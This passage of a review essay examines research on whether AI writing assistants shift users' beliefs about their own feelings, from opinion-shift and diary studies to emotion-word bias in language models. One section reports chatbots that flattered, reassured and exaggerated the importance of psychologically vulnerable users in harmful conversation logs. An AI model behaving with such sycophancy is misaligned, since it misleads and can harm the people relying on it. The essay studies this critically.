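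Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, measured a belief about the self called locus of control, which is the extent to which people think that they, rather than other people or fate, determine what happens to them. The researchers had 462 people rate themselves on four statements, such as "If I work hard, I will succeed", write a LinkedIn summary, and rate themselves again. One group wrote unaided, one used ordinary GPT-4, one used an assistant that wrote active, first-person sentences, and one used an assistant that wrote impersonal, passive sentences. One text written with AI included the sentence "External factors have significantly influenced my career trajectory."

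The impersonal assistant wrote an average of 44% of the characters in people's summaries of their own careers, and the active one wrote 56%. On a five-point scale, people's ratings of how much control they had changed by only −0.02 points with the impersonal assistant and +0.06 with the active one. None of the AI groups differed significantly from the people who wrote alone.

This is the best evidence so far against assuming that accepted wording becomes belief, but it is far from decisive. Each group had roughly 115 people, and an experiment would need several hundred per group to reliably detect a shift as small as the one Jakesch and colleagues found. A few sentences on LinkedIn may also be less likely to change a belief about one's power over life in general than a belief about one phone call.

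Fu and colleagues instead emphasise that employed people moved slightly towards a sense of control (0.05 points), while people without jobs moved slightly away from it (0.03 points). These averages include people who wrote without AI, and the two groups differed in many ways besides having a job. Writing a career summary while out of work could be discouraging even without an assistant. Conversations with GPT-4o had a similarly small effect on how people described themselves.

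### Identity shift and the question of an audience

In experiments on self-presentation published in 1992, Dianne Tice found that people who acted introverted or extroverted later described themselves as more like the part they had played, especially if they had played it in public. In *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments*, Gonzales and Hancock (2008) adapted her method for the internet and called the effect identity shift.

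They asked 76 students to answer four questions, about topics such as holidays and pastimes, as either an introvert or an extrovert. Half typed their answers anonymously into a text document. The other half gave their names and other personal details and posted their answers on a blog. Afterwards, everyone privately rated how extroverted they really were, on a scale from 10 to 110.

| Where they wrote | Average after writing as an introvert | Average after writing as an extrovert |
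|---|---|---|
| Public blog | 63 | 77 |
| Private document | 81 | 71 |

Participants who posted publicly described themselves in line with the part they had played, introvert or extrovert. Among those who wrote privately, the difference between the two groups was in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant.

This looks reassuring for diaries. If only public statements have a lasting effect, the woman can write "guilty" in private without feeling obliged to keep feeling guilty. It also makes it harder to apply the opinion-shift findings to diaries, because Jakesch and colleagues had people write what looked like a post in a public discussion. Some of the shift may have come from imagining readers, whom a diary usually lacks. A therapist who reads a client's entries, or an app that answers them, might partly serve as an audience.

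Gonzales and Hancock encouraged all the students to base their answers on real experiences that fitted the assigned trait. In effect, this asked them to do biased scanning. The students who wrote privately did it too but didn't come to see themselves differently, so in this experiment selective remembering was not enough on its own.

But the result is fragile. Each of the four groups had only about 19 students, and nobody measured their personalities beforehand, so chance differences between the groups could explain some of the pattern. The students who had privately written as introverts had the highest average, which no theory of identity shift predicts. The public group both had an audience and gave their names, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

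Later work has not always found the effect. Dolan (2020), in *The identity shift effect may not extend to virtual reality environments*, reports an experiment by Jorge Peña of the University of California, Davis, in which presenting oneself in virtual reality did not produce a shift. The experiment used a different medium from the blog study, so it limits how far the effect extends more than it refutes that study. It would be more informative to repeat the blog study with several hundred students and test their personality before the writing as well as after.

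### From opinions to emotions

The case for expecting suggested emotion words to change beliefs about feelings can be set out as an argument:

1. When an assistant's suggestions favour one position on a public issue, writers' attitudes move towards that position.
2. People form beliefs about their own feelings in much the same way as they form such attitudes.
3. When assistants suggest words for feelings, they favour some feelings over others.
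4. So, when people write about their feelings with an assistant, their beliefs about those feelings move towards the ones it favours.

Premise 1 has good support, with randomised experiments on six topics and several thousand people. But the experiments share authors, so a replication by an unconnected team would add more than another topic from the same team. The experiments also measured attitudes soon after a single session, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants was probably temporary. A diary writer may see suggestions every evening for a year, and nobody knows whether the effects would add up or each fade before the next session.

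Most of the doubt concerns premise 2. Few people have direct experience of fracking, so they put up little resistance to a fluent sentence about it. The woman, however, took part in the phone call and can remember her mother's tone, what she wanted to shout and what kept her awake. People do use such knowledge to reject an assistant's suggestions. One interviewee in *Reactive Writers* turned down a suggestion because "that was not the thing I experienced", and another because it described something outside his or her own life. The result from Fu and colleagues also fits this objection.

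Having better evidence doesn't always protect people, though. Participants in the symptom experiments knew their own tiredness and worry firsthand, and many still accepted false ratings. Most people also know social media from daily use, but that example counts for less because the question was whether social media is good for society, which nobody can settle from experience alone.

The woman's evidence helps her more when it is clear. If she remembers wanting to slam the phone down, she will probably reject "guilty". If she remembers only a heaviness that began around lunchtime, she has little more evidence than someone who half-remembers two articles about fracking. Self-perception theory predicts that suggestions will influence her most in this second case, which is also when she is most likely to want help with the words.

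She is also less likely to find out she was wrong. Someone who adopts a poor argument about fracking may later hear a better one from a friend or read that the facts are different, but the woman can't look up what she felt on Sunday. If her sister says she sounded angry, the woman can answer that her sister wasn't the one feeling it.

Premise 2 is most plausible when the woman is making up her mind, in Moran's sense, how to feel about refusing her mother, rather than trying to discover what she felt on Sunday evening. One-sided reasons could change her view of whether her mother's request was fair, as they could change her view of standardised testing, but they have less bearing on what she remembers feeling. An experiment could give people the same suggestions, then ask both how they feel now about something they did and what they felt at the time. If the inference from opinions to emotions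 is right, the suggestions should shift answers to the first question more.

As for premise 3, the researchers biased their assistants on purpose. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 86% of the full sentences that the assistant proposed supported its assigned side. An instruction at the start of the text wasn't enough to achieve this, because when people argued strongly for the opposite view, GPT-3 began to continue their argument. The researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before each writer's latest sentence.

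An ordinary diary assistant has no such instruction to favour guilt. If the woman had written "I'm furious with Mum", it would probably have continued writing about anger, and its general tendencies would have made little difference. "I've felt off since Mum's call" names no specific emotion, so the emotion the assistant suggests depends much more on those tendencies. They would therefore have most effect on the entries of writers who are unsure what they feel, and self-perception theory expects these people to be the easiest to influence.

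## How language models talk about emotion

A diary assistant's language model may use some emotion words more often than people do, or make a text sound more cheerful, even when nobody has biased the assistant on purpose.

### A more hopeful tone

The early evidence came from simple tools such as smart replies, the short ready-made answers that email and chat programs offer. *AI-Based Writing Assistants for Emotional Tone* (Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg, 2026) reports that studies from 2018 to 2021 suggested writing assistants made people's messages more positive. In a 2023 experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, conversations became more positive when people used positive smart replies, but not when the replies were only displayed.

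Chatbots have a similar effect on longer texts. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, about 10,000 readers rated political paragraphs without knowing whether AI had helped write them. The same writers seemed more optimistic (by 9.6 points out of 100) and more hopeful (by 9.1), but less angry (by 3.7) and less disgusted (by 3.5), when they used AI. The writers could edit the AI's text, but they did so only 23% of the time and usually changed very little.

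The AI changed readers' impressions less when the writer gave it more information. Averaged over 20 rating scales, the difference was 10.5 points when the model was given only a number showing how strongly the writer agreed with a proposal, and 4.8 points when it rewrote her full paragraph. A one-line diary entry contains more than a number but much less than a paragraph, so the model's own tendencies can probably still influence the wording a good deal.

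In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) counted emotion words instead of asking readers. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft and revised it after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They counted emotion words with a dictionary that links words to eight basic emotions and to positive or negative sentiment.

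When students revised their own essays, the amount of emotional language typically changed by less than 5%. The models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. They also used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns, as the essays moved from personal experience towards impersonal argument. Even when asked to make only the necessary corrections, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

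Negative words increased in these essays, while readers of the political paragraphs saw less anger. Both can be true because a phrase such as "serious safety risks" contains negative words without making the writer sound angry. A text can gain emotional vocabulary while showing less of what the writer feels. Diary entries might lose less of the writer's feeling than opinion essays, since a model is probably less likely to suggest impersonal wording for a diary.

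Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. About half of those 55 had the model write much of their essay. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied. They had chosen how much to use the model, so they may have cared less about the essay from the start. Even so, a writer's satisfaction with a text is poor evidence that it sounds like her.

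People don't always want to sound more positive. Hagedorn and colleagues had 1,532 people write a one-sentence message to a bicycle repair shop during an imaginary negotiation. An assistant then advised them to sound either friendlier or more assertive, and left the rewording to them. The researchers expected the friendly advice to be more popular. In the first experiment, the kind of advice made no reliable difference to whether people changed their message. In the second, 53% changed it after advice to be assertive and 45% after advice to be friendly.

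The instructions had told participants to be tough negotiators, which probably made assertiveness more attractive. In a third experiment, people playing the recipient noticed the change in tone, and it affected their impression of the sender and their willingness to make concessions. The purpose of a text therefore affects which tone people want. A woman working up the courage to confront her mother may prefer a sentence that keeps her anger.

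### The words people choose and the words models choose

Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, tested whether language models could supply the words people had used for their own feelings. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their emotions, hid the emotion words and asked 14 models to fill them in. For example, they hid the word "afraid" in a post by someone with no acting experience who had won a film role and worried that the director would find out.

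GPT-4o, the best of the chat models, chose the writer's exact word 31% of the time. This is a strict test, since "angry" and "furious" could both fit the same post. Shu and colleagues also compared the basic emotions and sentiments suggested by the model's word and the writer's, using the same dictionary as Abdulhai and colleagues. By this measure, GPT-4o matched the writer fully in 39% of cases. Showing it four similar posts with their answers raised the figures to 36% and 44%.

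The best models overused "anxious", "overwhelmed", "ashamed", "frustrated", "grateful" and "relieved", whereas people often called themselves happy, scared, sad, tired or embarrassed. The models often put "frustrated" or "anxious" where people had written "disheartened", "irritated" or "restless". They also replaced "furious" with "angry" and "terrified" with "afraid", which fits the milder tone that readers noticed in the political paragraphs.

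A diary assistant that did this every evening would describe quite different bad days with the same few words, making the writer's emotional granularity look lower than it is. Shu and colleagues don't list "guilty" among the overused words. On their evidence, the woman might just as easily have received "anxious" or "overwhelmed".

The study also leaves out people like her. A post qualified only if it contained a word from a list of 271 emotions, so the person who wrote it had already named the feeling. Someone who wrote only that she felt "off" probably wouldn't have been in the data.

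### One typical kind of guilt

An emotion word may not mean quite the same thing in a model's text as it does when a person uses it. People feel guilty in different ways. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday may blame only herself, while someone who refuses her mother a favour may feel guilty and still think the request was unfair.

In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), researchers at Pennsylvania State University compared how people and models see such differences. They wrote 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. Each described an event and an emotion, such as guilt, and the reader had to imagine having experienced both. Seventy-two Americans and eight models rated the scenarios on 17 questions, for instance how pleasant the situation was or how much effort it took.

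The answers place each scenario at a point in a space with 17 dimensions. All the guilt scenarios together form a cloud of points, and so do all the anger scenarios. The researchers measured the distance between two clouds by how far one would have to move the points of the first to turn it into the second. They then calculated a ratio:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{within}}}$$

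$D_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance between the clouds of two different emotions. $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two random halves of the same emotion's cloud, so for guilt it is small when all the examples of guilt are similar.

Every model's ratings separated the emotions more sharply than people's did and varied less within each emotion. A simple statistical program predicting the emotion from the 17 ratings scored 0.26 on people's answers and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models' answers, where 1 is perfect. The models also resembled one another more than different groups of people did, so a second assistant from another company may not give the woman a very different view of her guilt.

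Some of the variety in the human answers came from differences between people. About four people rated each scenario, and each person saw only 30 of the 270, while each model rated them all. The researchers repeated their analyses with controls for this noise. They also found that participants differed from one another in consistent ways, which careless answers wouldn't explain.

A model can have sharply defined emotion categories and still apply them differently from a person, for example by choosing guilt where someone else would choose anger. When the researchers removed the emotion's name from the scenarios, the models chose an emotion other than the intended one 47% of the time on average. The researchers didn't give people the same test, so people might also have disagreed with the intended answers.

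The experiment measured ratings rather than writing. A model with a uniform concept of guilt might still write a specific sentence about it if the user supplied specific details. If the user's entry is vague, the model can only describe its typical version of guilt.

That typical version may also fit some cultures better than others. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, which found that AI suggestions make writing more Western in style and reduce cultural nuance. For example, "setting a boundary" describes refusing a parent as healthy, but a woman from a family that expects obedience might otherwise have written that she had been disrespectful.

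Telling the model where a user comes from may not solve this. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, asking models to answer as people of particular nationalities left the structure of the models' emotion concepts almost unchanged. But all the human participants lived in the United States, so the study can't show how closely the models match people elsewhere.

### Handing the user's words back in a new form

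Chatbots also restate what users tell them. The essay *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* (Kim, 2026) argues that this can influence people without contradicting them or adding a new emotion word, because the chatbot returns a tidier version of their account. According to Kim, restating the user's language in "a more polished and semantically confident form" was the most frequent behaviour in a study of chatbot conversations, occurring in 36.3% of messages.

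The figure comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't support this description. The researchers analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. The conversations covered topics such as faster-than-light travel and a planned wedding to a chatbot character. This sample can't show how often a chatbot restates what someone says about an ordinary bad day.

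Moore and colleagues also used a different definition. They counted messages that restated the user's words to show understanding, often in shorter form. The restatement didn't have to be more polished, and they excluded interpretations that added something. Their instructions give "It sounds like an incredibly painful and unfair experience" as an example not to count. By this rule, "It sounds as if you feel guilty about something you told her" wouldn't count either, because the woman never mentioned guilt.

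Chatbots praised, encouraged or reassured the user more often than they used restatement. The full counts in the paper by Moore and colleagues show that they did so in 65% of messages, averaged across participants, and attached grand importance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. However, an online summary by Moore and colleagues calls restatement the most common form of sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery.

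Even the 36.3% figure is uncertain, because a Gemini model labelled the messages, and in a small check, human raters agreed with only three of the nine it had labelled as restatements. If that proportion held for all the messages it labelled this way, the true share would be about 12%. But nine messages are too few to establish this, and Moore and colleagues suggest that the model may be better than people at recognising summaries.

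Kim also worries that even an accurate restatement could cut short a person's search for their own word, when the search may be what calms them. Kim cites the 2007 brain-scanning experiment by Lieberman and colleagues, but its participants chose between two words on a screen, so it can't show that searching for a word helps. The worry is still reasonable for a diary, where people may search for a word to find out what they feel as well as to calm down.

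### Which findings may be out of date

Developers have since released successors to most of the models in these studies. The political paragraphs came from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o. Most of the conversations that Moore and colleagues could trace to a specific model used GPT-4o, and about 12% used GPT-5. Hagedorn and colleagues collected their messages in early 2023 with a small program that only classified the tone of a text. Their results therefore concern how people respond to advice, not how chatbots write.

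The accuracy figures from Shu and colleagues are probably the most dated. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and older models, and the larger models in every family did better. The smallest version of Gemma 2 found the writer's exact word 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the largest. Small models are still relevant to diaries, though, because Pixel Journal runs its model on the phone, which limits the model's size.

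Newer models aren't necessarily closer to people in every respect. Among the eight models in *Too Categorical to be Human*, the recent GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash separated emotions most sharply and showed the least variety within each one. The researchers also examined the Olmo 3 family of models at several stages of training. Variety within each emotion was low from the beginning, so the later training in following instructions can't have been the original cause.

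### How "off" becomes "guilty"

If the woman asks her assistant to put "I've felt off since Mum's call" more clearly, the easiest way is to replace "off" with a more specific word, although the entry doesn't show which word is right. Once the model has written "I felt guilty", it has to say what she felt guilty about, so it adds a typical cause.

| She wrote | The assistant suggests | What changes |
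|---|---|---|
| "off" | "guilty" | A vague state, perhaps a physical one, becomes a particular emotion |
| "since" | "for" | The time when it began becomes the reason for it |
| "I've felt" | "I felt" | A feeling that continues now sounds finished |
| "Mum's call" | "setting a boundary" | An interpretation takes the place of the event |
| "Mum" | "my mother" | The family word becomes a formal one |

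The most important loss may be her uncertainty. Later readers, including the woman herself, could tell from "off" that she didn't yet know what was wrong. Similarly, in one of the essays about self-driving cars, a student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready" for them, and Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" when asked only to correct the grammar.

The new sentence also leaves out the call, so she has less reason to think about it again when she rereads the entry.

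### When clearer and kinder wording is what the user wants

Defenders of such suggestions can reply that the woman asked for a clearer sentence and got one. People's first words for their feelings aren't always their best, and she may have written "off" only because she was tired, then recognised "guilty" as soon as she saw it.

Shu and colleagues found some support for this. They gave three emotion experts 213 posts in which the best model's word differed substantially from the writer's, without saying which was which. Most of the experts preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89. They tended to choose the model's words for being more specific or closer to textbook definitions, and the writers' words for fitting the rest of the post. But they often disagreed with one another, and because they couldn't ask the writers what they had felt, they could judge only which word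 was more plausible.

The writers of the political paragraphs also usually preferred the AI's version, although they generally disliked the idea of AI changing the emotions they seemed to express. They may not have noticed the changes, or may have accepted them in return for clearer writing. To find out which, the researchers recruited another 669 writers and warned some of them about the kinds of distortion that people had found least acceptable. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own, which suggests that many people accept such changes in return for clearer writing.

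However, the researchers had asked which paragraph people would use to explain their opinion to someone else. That resembles a message to the woman's mother more than a diary entry. In a message, she can choose "I felt a bit guilty" to keep the peace while knowing that she is angry. In her diary, she may be trying to find out whether she is angry, and a gentler sentence could keep her from finding out.

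Someone who asks an assistant only to make her account of a phone call clearer may not notice that the suggested phrase "setting a boundary" also excuses her. If she had asked for a kinder account, she would know that the assistant was changing how the call sounds.

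## Studies of AI help in diaries, gratitude writing and reframing

People who write about their own lives with an AI assistant are doing much the same as the woman with her diary, so studies of them bear more directly on her case than experiments with political essays or false heartbeats. Most of these studies are very recent, however. Of the 45 that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 38 appeared in 2025 or the first half of 2026, and the participants were mostly young and connected with universities.

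Two early examples from 2024 are DiaryMate, which let people write a personal diary with a language model, and MindfulDiary, a chatbot that helped psychiatric patients keep a journal. Later studies have looked more closely at how such help affects writers, including whether they still see the text as their own.

### Ownership and authenticity

Ownership means that a text feels like the writer's own, and authenticity means that it fits who she is or what she feels now. A text can have either without the other. For example, a line in a friend's letter might describe a woman exactly without being hers, while an angry message she typed at night is hers even if she doesn't recognise herself in it the next morning.

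Yang and colleagues measured ownership by asking people how much they agreed with the statement "I identify this text as my own writing." For authenticity, they asked separately whether the text represented the writer's "current self" and her "aspired self", the person she hopes to be. The sentence "I can say no to Mum and feel calm about it" might fit the woman's hopes but be false tonight. A therapist might still want her to consider it, but it would mislead her as a record of how she felt on Sunday.

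A low ownership rating isn't necessarily a sign of harm. Someone who says that an AI's paragraph is not her own writing may just be stating who wrote it. Ownership also depends on the effort people put into something, their control over it and their familiarity with it, according to research that Yang and colleagues cite.

In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study of professional writing, 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with AI coaching. Their sense of ownership was 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale for the two texts they wrote with AI than for the email. Each kind of help came with a different task, so the tasks may explain some of the drop. For instance, people may feel more attached to an email than to a business proposal.

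Half the participants received suggestions that imitated a sample of their earlier writing. This restored 0.43 points of their sense of ownership, and the share of AI text in their writing was five percentage points higher. In a diary, the same technique could make "I felt guilty for setting a boundary" sound more like the woman without making it more likely to be true. She might then accept it more readily, with less checking.

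### Rewriting a stressful experience

Yang and colleagues studied cognitive reframing in the summer of 2024. Of the 28 participants, 27 were graduate students, and none reported a current mental health diagnosis or treatment. Each spent 10 to 15 minutes writing about a recent stressful experience, as if in a journal, with instructions to explore their deepest feelings about it. They then rated their emotions and their text.

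GPT-4o rewrote each entry in the first person. Its instructions included suggesting ways to act on the writer's values. Participants read only the finished version, without the reasoning that led to it, and then repeated the ratings.

| What participants rated | Scale | Average change | How many changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 1–5 | −0.61 | 17 of 28 went down |
| Positive feelings | 1–5 | +0.05 | 9 went up, 8 went down |
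| Intensity of the emotion they named | 0–10 | −1.39 | 21 went down |
| Text fits the self they hope to be | 1–5 | +0.61 | 15 went up |
| Text fits their current self | 1–5 | −1.29 | 19 went down |
| Text is their own writing | 1–5 | −1.93 | 22 went down |

Participants felt less bad after reading the new version but, on average, hardly any happier. They thought it was a better description than their own entry of the person they wanted to be, but a much worse description of the person they were now.

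The study had no control group, so it can't show that the rewriting caused the relief. Participants had just spent up to 15 minutes dwelling on something stressful, which can temporarily worsen mood. They might have felt better within a few minutes even if they had only reread their own entry or looked out of the window. They could also guess that the researchers hoped a kinder story would help.

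The lack of a control group is a smaller problem for the ratings of the texts, because participants were judging two different pieces of writing, and a few minutes' wait probably wouldn't have stopped them recognising their own prose. But the study can't show whether the rewrites fit participants' current selves less well because of the kinder interpretation or the unfamiliar style. Researchers could separate the two by having GPT-4o rewrite some entries in its usual style without making them more positive.

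Some participants felt relief even though they thought the new text fitted them less well. Twenty-one of the 28 felt less intense emotion and 19 thought the fit was worse, so at least 12 must have done both.

Participants who found that a reframe fit poorly with their current self may still have accepted the new interpretation but disliked the wording. One called the reframes "understandable and valid" but said that the tone was unnatural and that they would never write that way.

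### A mirror, another self or an outsider

In interviews, participants described the rewritten entries in three main ways. Some called the AI a mirror that showed them their own thoughts. Others felt they were reading about another, more positive or capable self who spoke in their voice. Still others treated the text as advice from an outsider (a "social actor", in Yang and colleagues' term) and judged it as they would advice from a friend or a stranger.

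Many people who saw a mirror valued a particular word in it. One was impressed by the word "often", because a flat "I don't" would have been too absolute for what they felt. Another said that reading the AI's version reduced the mental load of feeling something and finding words for it at the same time. This is the strongest argument for co-writing in a diary, since someone who doesn't have to search for words may think more about what happened.

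One participant, who had written about a past relationship, said that GPT-4o gave her the word "beneficial", and added, "I had not thought about my relationship in that way." This is the study's clearest case of supplied wording leading a writer to a new thought about her own life. It's unclear whether she still saw the relationship that way a week later, or whether a question such as "What was good about it?" would have prompted the same thought.

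Reading about another self encouraged some participants and discouraged others. One said the text made it clearer who they wanted to be, and another could see himself growing into the larger role it described. But a participant whose visa problems kept him from visiting his family felt inadequate when he read about steps he could not take. Someone else said the positive tone made "my dark side seem even darker."

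Many objections concerned the AI's use of "I". One participant wanted to ask it, "Why are you trying to be me?" Another felt that it was putting words in their mouth, but was open to suggestions in a different voice. On this view, "You may have felt guilty" would be easier to accept than "I felt guilty" because it names the same emotion but leaves the person free to disagree. But one participant, who had met judgemental mental health professionals, preferred the first person because it sounded like their own thoughts and carried no judgement.

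The outsider's advice often seemed patronising or generic. One participant said positive reminders worked only if they came from himself or someone whose opinion he valued. He said he didn't care what an AI thought, "because it doesn't think."

Yang and colleagues explain these reactions by how closely the text resembled the writer's view of herself. Writers saw the text as a mirror when the resemblance was close, as another self when it was partial, and as an outsider when it was weak. This is plausible, but the reaction could also affect how much resemblance a writer sees, since someone who distrusts AI may look for differences. The participants also don't divide into three types. The person who admired "often" also complained of having words put in their mouth, so a single rewrite can seem accurate in one sentence and intrusive in the next.

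Participants could highlight, delete or change parts of the new version. One objected to the claim that they would "commit" to embracing their identity, because they did not feel confident enough to say so aloud. Another corrected a passage where GPT-4o had misinterpreted the original. Others changed sentences that sounded unnatural or gave generic advice.

Some problems were harder to fix by editing. One woman had described her worry in detail, right up to the last moment of a stressful event. She found that the rewrite had reduced this to a happy ending and smoothed over "all the jagged parts" she wanted to keep. To fix it, she would have had to restore most of her own entry.

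Participants gave their ratings before they edited, so the low scores apply to text they had read but not yet accepted. Nobody knows how much ownership or fit the edits restored. A diary writer who keeps only two sentences of a rewrite and changes both may feel quite differently about the result.

### Finishing sentences or asking questions

In the largest of these studies, Bui and colleagues randomly assigned 401 people to write either a letter thanking a particular person or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. GPT-4o completed sentences for half of each group (co-writing) and asked the other half questions (scaffolding). Everyone wrote for at least 15 minutes and answered questionnaires before and after.

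The researchers kept the co-writing assistant unusually restrained, telling it to add only 5 to 15 words at a time, imitate the writer's exact voice, keep to the details she had mentioned and avoid words such as "truly" and "deeply". The results may not hold for an assistant that writes longer or more emotional text.

Participants' gratitude, life satisfaction and positive feelings rose on average, but so did their negative feelings. Writing to a parent about years of sacrifices might well bring up sadness or guilt along with gratitude.

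Co-writing led to a larger gain in positive feelings than scaffolding. The balance of positive over negative feelings rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points in the co-writing groups and stayed the same or fell by up to half a point in the scaffolding groups, which are small differences on a scale from −24 to 24. Bui and colleagues tested six measures of well-being without correcting for the number of tests, so the result for positive feelings alone (p = 0.037) could easily be due to chance, but the result for the balance of feelings (p = 0.007) is stronger.

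No group wrote without AI, and earlier research has found that gratitude writing by itself can improve well-being. The experiment therefore shows how the two kinds of AI help differed, but not whether either caused the overall gains. It may also understate the effect of questions, because 16% of the people in the scaffolding groups who gave feedback said that the assistant was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11% in the co-writing groups.

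Life satisfaction also rose after this single session, but 15 minutes is too short for a person's life to change much, so the rise may reflect a better mood. Mood could also affect measures of self-understanding taken straight after a writing exercise, since people who feel better may describe themselves more favourably regardless of what they have learned.

The results on **ownership** depended on how the researchers asked about it. Participants answered the question "To whom should this text belong?" on a 200-point slider from "Me" to "AI". People in the scaffolding groups chose points closer to "Me", but the difference was clear only among those who wrote private reflections, where it was about 22 points. The researchers also measured ownership with five statements, such as "I feel like I am the author of the text", and found no reliable difference between the two kinds of help.

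With the slider, people have to divide the text between themselves and the AI, so they may report a small AI contribution that they would otherwise overlook. Someone can fully agree that she is the author of a letter and still credit the AI with a few phrases. Whatever the reason, the difference appeared in the kind of writing most like a diary.

On average, people accepted 12% of the completions in letters and 18% in reflections. Those who accepted more placed the ownership slider closer to the AI (a correlation of −0.43, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They also felt less in control and less like they had led the writing, but enjoyed using the system more.

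These correlations can't show that accepting suggestions weakened people's sense of agency. People who have little to say, or who don't care much about the exercise, may accept more suggestions and also feel less involved. A lower sense of agency is also partly accurate, since people who accept more of the AI's words have written less of the text.

Accepting the AI's suggestions had no reliable connection with changes in well-being. If co-writing improved people's mood because they adopted the AI's grateful phrases, those who adopted the most should have gained the most. Perhaps reading warm phrases was enough, as in the opinion-shift experiments, where even people who accepted nothing changed their attitudes. One participant mostly ignored the suggested text but said "it spurred my thought process". Or people may have felt better because co-writing was easier to use.

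In written feedback, 12% of people in the scaffolding groups said the help made them think more deeply, compared with 2% in the co-writing groups. Co-writers more often said the help interrupted their thoughts (13% against 6%). One co-writer had something in mind, "then boom, I am reading what it is writing." Questions could also interrupt. Another participant described pausing to read a question, only for the pause to count as inactivity and trigger the next question.

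Bui and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 score how deeply each text expressed feelings, on a scale from 1 to 3. The kind of AI help made no reliable difference, but all four groups averaged between 2.6 and 2.9, which left little room for either kind to raise the scores. The scale also measured how openly people wrote about feelings, and a co-written sentence can express a deep feeling that the writer doesn't have.

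### Questions compared with writing alone

Unlike the gratitude experiment, a study of actors compared AI-assisted writing with unaided writing. Actors often keep a diary in the voice of the character they are rehearsing. In *Actor's Note*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) had 29 actors do this for two weeks. All of them wrote alone for the first two days. Then 14 actors, chosen at random, wrote for six days with questions from an AI and then six days without them, while the other 15 did the reverse.

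The AI read the script and offered three questions at a time, such as how the character felt after a particular scene, but it wrote none of the diary. In the first six-day period, actors who received questions found the writing less of a burden than actors who didn't (by 1.26 points on a seven-point scale). They also felt more confident about their acting (by 0.99 points) and more motivated (by 0.60). Actors took an average of 142 seconds to start an entry with AI questions and 228 seconds without them.

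With the questions, the actors' entries also contained about one more negative emotion word and about half a positive one more per hundred words, and used "I" and similar words more often. The actors rated their understanding of their characters an average of 0.24 points higher with the questions, but chance could explain that difference in such a small study.

So the diaries became more emotional without a detectable gain in understanding. The differences in word counts are less certain than they look, because Kang and colleagues treated the 371 entries as independent, although each actor wrote about a dozen.

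The actors were describing invented people. If the script allows it, an actor can decide that her character feels guilty, and nobody can say she is wrong. The woman with the diary has less freedom because her answer has to fit what happened on Sunday and how she has felt since. The study is therefore better evidence that questions help people start writing than that they help people understand their own emotions.

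Some effects seemed to outlast the help. Actors who had the questions first said afterwards that they still remembered them (an average of 5.00 on a seven-point scale) and had begun to ask themselves similar ones (4.73). This could help if the questions are good, but a diary writer whose assistant keeps asking what she feels guilty about might also keep asking herself that after she deletes the app.

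### Scales, journals and chatbots

The format in which people record an emotion affects how much a later reader can learn from the entry. In *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 33 people in India an app with three ways to record their emotions. Most used the app for about a week. In the quick version, they placed their mood on a chart of pleasantness and energy, picked emotions from a list and noted their circumstances. They could also answer four written questions, such as what had sparked the feeling, or talk to a chatbot about it.

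Of the 505 entries, 433 were quick, 52 used the written questions and only 20 used the chatbot. A technical fault had also lost chatbot data from four participants. The emotions people selected did not differ significantly between the formats in how pleasant or energetic they were, or in how many emotions people chose at a time.

This doesn't show that talking to a chatbot leaves people's emotion words unchanged. All three formats began with the same chart and list, so people had already named their feelings before they wrote anything or saw the chatbot's first reply. They also chose the format themselves, and may have saved the longer ones for feelings that were harder to explain.

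The longer entries made the words people selected easier to interpret. People used "sleepy" for exhaustion after a night train, for a lack of motivation at work and for grogginess on waking. One participant selected only "depressed", then described a fight with her husband and said his failure to understand her had worn her out. Another chose "hopeful" and explained that she was also "excited stressed" about the work ahead. The quick entry would have left out much of this, even though the selected word was not wrong.

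More than a third of the participants found the list of emotions restrictive. They wanted words it lacked, such as "betrayed", "confused", "blank" and "neutral". Participants who had more difficulty identifying their emotions were slightly less likely to use the quick format. One said she turned to the written questions when she couldn't tell where her feeling belonged on the chart. These participants seem to have used writing to find out what they felt as well as to record it.

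### Changes over several weeks

Very few studies follow people for longer than a session or a week. In *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, Fan and Liu (2025) asked 16 adults in China with mild to moderate distress to talk to Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, twice a week for four weeks. Participants chose the topics, wrote diary entries about the conversations and returned for a final interview two weeks after the last conversation.

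The share of words in participants' messages that overlapped with the chatbot's wording rose from 14.8% in the first week to 31.6% in the fourth. Participants also referred to the chatbot's earlier statements more often, and positive emotion words rose from 2.3% to 3.5% of what they wrote. Over the same period, their average score on a questionnaire about meaning-making, or how people interpret difficult events and find purpose in them, rose from 23.8 to 28.4.

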